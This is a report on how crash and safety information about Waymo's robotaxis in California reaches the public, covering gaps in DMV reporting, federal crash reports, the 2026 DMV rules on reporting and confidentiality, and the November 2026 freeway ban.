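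## Which safety information reaches the public, and by what route

Waymo's application is one of several sources from which outsiders might learn how safe its cars are. The company also reports to the DMV, the CPUC and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, and publishes its own figures.

### The gap in the DMV's crash reports

Until 2026 the DMV required companies with testing permits to file two kinds of regular report. They had to report a collision during testing within 10 days and their disengagements once a year. After Waymo began charging passengers, these rules no longer covered most of its driving in California.

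Early in 2026 The Frisc, a San Francisco news site, compared Waymo's DMV reports for 2024 and 2025 with incidents it knew about from other sources. Four were missing:

- On 19 January 2025, a six-car pileup in the South of Market district killed a man and his dog and damaged a Waymo.
- On 16 February 2025, the cyclist Jenifer Hanki hit a door that a Waymo's passengers had opened into a bike lane. According to her lawsuit, the impact threw her into a second Waymo and she was severely injured.
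- In the fall of 2025, a Waymo ran over KitKat, a well-known corner-store cat.
- On 30 November 2025, a Waymo hit a dog, whose owners later had it put down.

It is unclear whether Waymo was at fault in any of them. Yet the company had told the DMV about hitting a raccoon on Highway 280 and running over a vacuum cleaner. The raccoon report may be simple to explain, since a human was at the wheel and the car was perhaps on a test. The vacuum cleaner report is harder to explain because that car was driving itself.

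The DMV would not tell The Frisc when Waymo drives under its testing permits and when it drives under its deployment permit, so an outsider couldn't tell whether a missing report broke a rule. The DMV said Waymo did not have to report the crashes involving the cat and the dog, and it referred questions about the other two crashes to Waymo. Julia Ilina, a Waymo spokesperson, said the reporting requirement covered only testing. If she is right, the gap in reporting was a fault in the rules.

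The gap also weakens public crash reporting as an answer to concerns about hidden crashes, though it was a reasonable one at the time of the lawsuit in early 2022. Companies had to report crashes publicly during testing, but by 2025 that requirement covered only a small and unknown share of Waymo's driving.

Waymo's reports give its own version of events. The Frisc noticed that Waymo avoids the verbs "crash", "hit" and "collide" in them, and instead writes that cars and objects "make contact". In a July 2024 report, a cyclist "reached out a hand and made contact with the front passenger side" of a stationary Waymo, then fell. Waymo said it was reporting the incident because a media report had alleged a crash and the cyclist had reported an injury.

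### Federal crash reports

NHTSA has required crash reports from self-driving car companies since 2021 under Standing General Order 2021-01. The order covers commercial service as well as testing. The Frisc found reports about the cat, the dog and Hanki's crash in the agency's public database. For Waymo's commercial driving in 2025, the federal reports were a better source than the state's.

NHTSA's crash-reporting order, as first issued, let a company ask the agency to keep three items confidential: the software version, whether the car was inside its operational design domain (the conditions it is designed to drive in), and the written account of the crash. Without them, a reader still learns when and where a crash happened, but little about why. In 2022 Waymo redacted information about what a car does when it ends up somewhere it shouldn't be, a subject close to the second item.

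California lawmakers also worried that the database might not last. They pointed out that the Trump administration had already removed government data in other fields, such as climate science.

### What the DMV changed in April 2026

On 28 April 2026 the DMV adopted new rules and summarized them in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The most important change for crash information is in the deployment rules, California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, which now require a company in commercial service to send the DMV the full federal report on every California crash that the federal order covers. If NHTSA withdraws that order, California will keep applying the June 2025 version. The DMV can also demand video and sensor data from the 30 seconds before a collision.

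This closes the gap that The Frisc found, at least for what Waymo must file. The other new reports cover testing more thoroughly than commercial service.

| Report to the DMV | Testing | Commercial driverless service |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | Full federal report | Full federal report |
| System failures that make a driver take over | Monthly | Does not apply without a driver |
| Cars stuck in a traffic lane | Monthly, for driverless cars | Quarterly |
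| Miles driven autonomously | Monthly | Quarterly |
| Hard braking | Monthly | No regular report |
| Police notices of traffic violations | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |

For each stuck car, the company must report the location to within a few yards, how long the car stood there, who or what moved it, and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or stopped on rail tracks. The company must also state whether several of its cars got stuck close together. The first quarterly reports were due for the first full quarter after the rules took effect, probably July to September 2026.

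The Frisc had expected the new rules to expose "phantom braking", in which a car brakes sharply for an object that isn't there and the driver behind can run into it. But once a company's cars are in commercial service, its regular reports include phantom stops only if they lead to a crash. During testing, the California DMV's *Order to Adopt* requires companies to report all hard stops on roads with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or more, along with whatever the system perceived. A company must also submit a year of this data when it first applies for a deployment permit.

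The DMV abolished disengagement reports because, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*, they "did not provide meaningful safety insights", since they included routine and precautionary takeovers. This reasoning has some merit, as a test driver who took over out of caution near a school counted the same as one whose car had lost track of the road. The new measure counts only takeovers that respond to a system failure, so it should be more informative, but it also relies more on the company's judgment of whether the system failed. Commenters on the draft rules had asked for the change.

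SVLG, a Silicon Valley business group, objected that the draft rules' reports on individual vehicles risked "sharing confidential customer data". The concern is reasonable for a privately owned car, because records of its movements also show where its owner went. The DMV's final rules let companies omit times, locations and vehicle numbers from the reports on stuck cars if the cars are privately owned and not in commercial use, an exception that does not cover robotaxis.

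Justin Kloczko of Consumer Watchdog thought the draft was an improvement but objected that it set no performance standard. That is still largely true. A company must now complete at least 50,000 miles of testing at each stage before it deploys ordinary-sized cars, a minimum that did not exist when Waymo applied, but there is no maximum crash rate.

### Who decides what stays confidential

The DMV's director, Steve Gordon, said the rules would enhance "public safety and transparency", but neither set of rules requires the DMV to publish the new reports. Anyone can request them under the public records act, but the company can redact them first.

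The testing rules end with a section on confidential business information that also covers deployment applications. It works as follows:

1. The company provides a redacted version of its application or data when it files.
2. It identifies what it considers confidential and justifies the redactions.
3. The DMV may have to release the redacted version if someone asks for it.

The definition of confidential information includes trade secrets protected by section 1060 of the Evidence Code, the provision Waymo relied on in 2022. The DMV probably added the section containing this definition late in the process, since the list of proposed sections in its *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) ends just before that section's number.

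This is better than what happened in 2021, when the DMV asked Waymo for redactions only after a request had arrived. A written justification gives officials something to check, and a requester could ask to see it. But the section does not require anyone at the DMV to check it, and it sets no penalty for redacting too much and no procedure for a requester who objects. The public records act still requires the DMV to justify what it withholds, but a department that has usually accepted companies' redactions could easily continue to do so. A disputed passage could then end up in court, as Waymo's did.

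There will also be more to dispute, because applicants must now submit a description of a safety case, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system does not pose an unreasonable risk. The description must cover, among other things:

- how the company investigates incidents, finds their root causes and considers corrective measures;
- examples of safety incidents it has detected and what it did about them;
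- when a car calls for remote help, what the helper sees, and the average and longest delays on the connection;
- how it tests the system against dangerous situations, both known and unknown.

The first of these is close to what Waymo fought to protect. Its 2022 complaint, as quoted by Automotive Fleet, argued that its assessments of collisions would reveal "potential technological remediation" to competitors. Waymo could plausibly make the same argument about a method of investigation in a safety case. The argument would be much less plausible for the examples of past incidents, at least those that other people saw.

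The DMV reduced the conflict by limiting what it asks for in two ways. The description of the system's design need only cover "non-proprietary" aspects, so a company would struggle to justify redacting it. The DMV also asks for a description of the evidence rather than all of the evidence, which it said could be "highly technical and voluminous". These limits mean the department may know less than it could. It may consult outside experts when it reviews a safety case, which would let someone other than the DMV and the company examine the argument without making it public.

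For air pollution, California's public records act makes emissions data public even when they are a trade secret, although a company can still protect secret data used to calculate them. The legislature decided in advance which facts the public should always get, so a factory owner cannot withhold them by marking a page confidential. A comparable rule for self-driving cars might make the time, place, severity and basic circumstances of every crash public, and leave the company's software analysis protected. Such a rule would settle the easy cases without a lawsuit, but the line would be harder to draw than for pollution, because an account of why a car failed to brake contains both kinds of information.

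### Two kinds of document that became public

In October 2021, the DMV released law enforcement interaction plans within weeks of a request for them. A company had to include these plans, which are for police and firefighters, in its deployment application. That same month, the DMV told Waymo about the request for Waymo's application. Emergencies were also among the subjects Waymo blacked out.

The release shows that the DMV did not regard everything about emergencies as secret. Waymo's redactions may still have been justified, because the documents may have had little in common. An interaction plan mostly tells other people what to do when they encounter the car. For example, a firefighter needs to know how to cut the power but doesn't need to know how the software decided to stop. Waymo reportedly redacted how the car itself responds when its driving system fails.

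The clearest publication requirement in the 2026 rules is that companies with driverless cars must now publish these plans. A plan must explain how to move the car out of traffic, get passengers out, put out a fire, and immobilize the car if it has an override. It must also describe the operational design domain, including the area, types of road, speeds, weather and times of day.

The second example comes from the CPUC, which posted Waymo's operational design domain in August 2026. In 2022 Waymo had wanted to hide the limits on its cars' ability to manage San Francisco's tunnels, curves and hills. A published domain can show that a car does not drive in a certain place or in certain weather, but not why, or how close it comes to failing where it does drive. The later publication therefore makes the 2022 redactions look excessive if they covered only lists of limits, but has little bearing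 on them if they covered the engineering behind those limits. Also, a limit that interested competitors in 2022 may be of no use to them four years later.

The CPUC has its own reporting requirements for companies that carry passengers, and the DMV's new rules leave them unchanged, according to Inside Global Tech, a legal blog. San Francisco has complained that Waymo hid basic operating data. The city could use such data to keep its buses and fire engines moving. Trip figures could help a competitor decide where to launch a service, but keeping them secret is harder to justify than keeping engineering methods secret, because an observer could count the cars given enough time.

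### Waymo's own figures

When The Frisc asked about the missing reports, Ilina pointed it to Waymo's online safety hub. By then, Waymo had driven 127 million miles without a human driver in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Austin. By its own count, its cars had been in 90 percent fewer severe-injury collisions than human drivers in those cities.

Two researchers told The Frisc they were not persuaded. Missy Cummings, a George Mason University professor and former NHTSA adviser, said the comparison was premature, partly because Waymo had done so little freeway driving. In her analysis, driverless cars in California crashed about as often as ride-share drivers, who crash six times as often as ordinary drivers. But her data cover three companies and end in November 2023, around the time Waymo's full commercial service in San Francisco began, so they provide little information about its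 current cars. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University said it would take 300 million miles without a death to be confident that the cars are at least as good as human drivers. Deaths are indeed too rare to measure over 127 million miles, but Waymo's figure was for severe injuries, which are more common.

Waymo's figures are useful evidence about how often its cars hurt people. But Waymo chose which figures to publish, and injury statistics cannot explain what went wrong in a particular crash. Hanki is trying to find that out through her lawsuit. Her lawyer told The Frisc that he was negotiating with Waymo over what the company could release in court and what was a trade secret.

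Outsiders and regulators also have to trust that a company's reports are honest. Waymo's former rival Cruise paid a $500,000 fine for filing a false report about a 2023 crash. One of its cars had severely injured a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path.

### The evidence for the November 2026 freeway ban

On 11 November 2026, the DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways by modifying the company's deployment permit, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the department announced the ban by email on 17 November, six days after it took effect.

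The DMV cited two recent incidents as its reasons. Three Waymos drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, which Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates to 5 November. On Highway 280 in San Francisco, a Waymo appeared to try to get past highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic. DMV spokesman Jonathan Groveman told KQED (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026) that the company's freeway driving was an "imminent hazard" because its cars kept entering active construction zones. He said similar incidents on 18 May had already led to restrictions and corrective action. KQED cites a June TechCrunch report that Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis to stop them driving into highway construction zones. Potter noted that the company had also halted its freeway rides in the state once before in 2026.

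Waymo replied that the Highway 101 incident caused no injuries or collisions. It said it was working with the DMV to resume freeway service, and it restricted freeway driving in its other markets while it evaluated its performance.

The public had a short official explanation, Waymo's reply, news of the recall, and a driver's video of the Highway 280 incident that was widely shared on social media. In its quoted statements, the DMV did not say why the earlier measures had not solved the problem or how many times Waymo's cars had entered construction zones. The DMV may well have known, because under the new rules it can order a company to identify every incident of a given type, hand over video, and explain what it has done to prevent another.

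It would be unfair to expect a full investigation report at that stage. The DMV can restrict a permit immediately if waiting for an investigation to finish would create a substantial likelihood of severe injury, and workers on a closed stretch of freeway are very exposed. Still, the regular reports can miss incidents like these. If a car enters a construction zone without hitting anything or getting stuck, neither the collision reports nor the reports on stuck cars have to include it. It might appear in a police notice if an officer saw it and wrote one.

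The ban also concerned the kind of information at issue in the lawsuit. The DMV had listed construction zones among its examples of conditions that an applicant had to disclose if its cars could not handle them, and Waymo had blacked out what its cars would do if they went somewhere they were not supposed to go. An engineer outside the company who wanted to know how Waymo's cars were meant to recognize a closed lane would have looked in that part of the application. Nothing suggests that the 2021 text would have helped anyone predict the failures of 2026, since Waymo's software and permit had both changed by then.

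The DMV told KQED that the ban would stay until Waymo "demonstrates to the Department" that it has fixed the problem. To do that, Waymo must submit data on the fix, and it may redact the public version of those data too.
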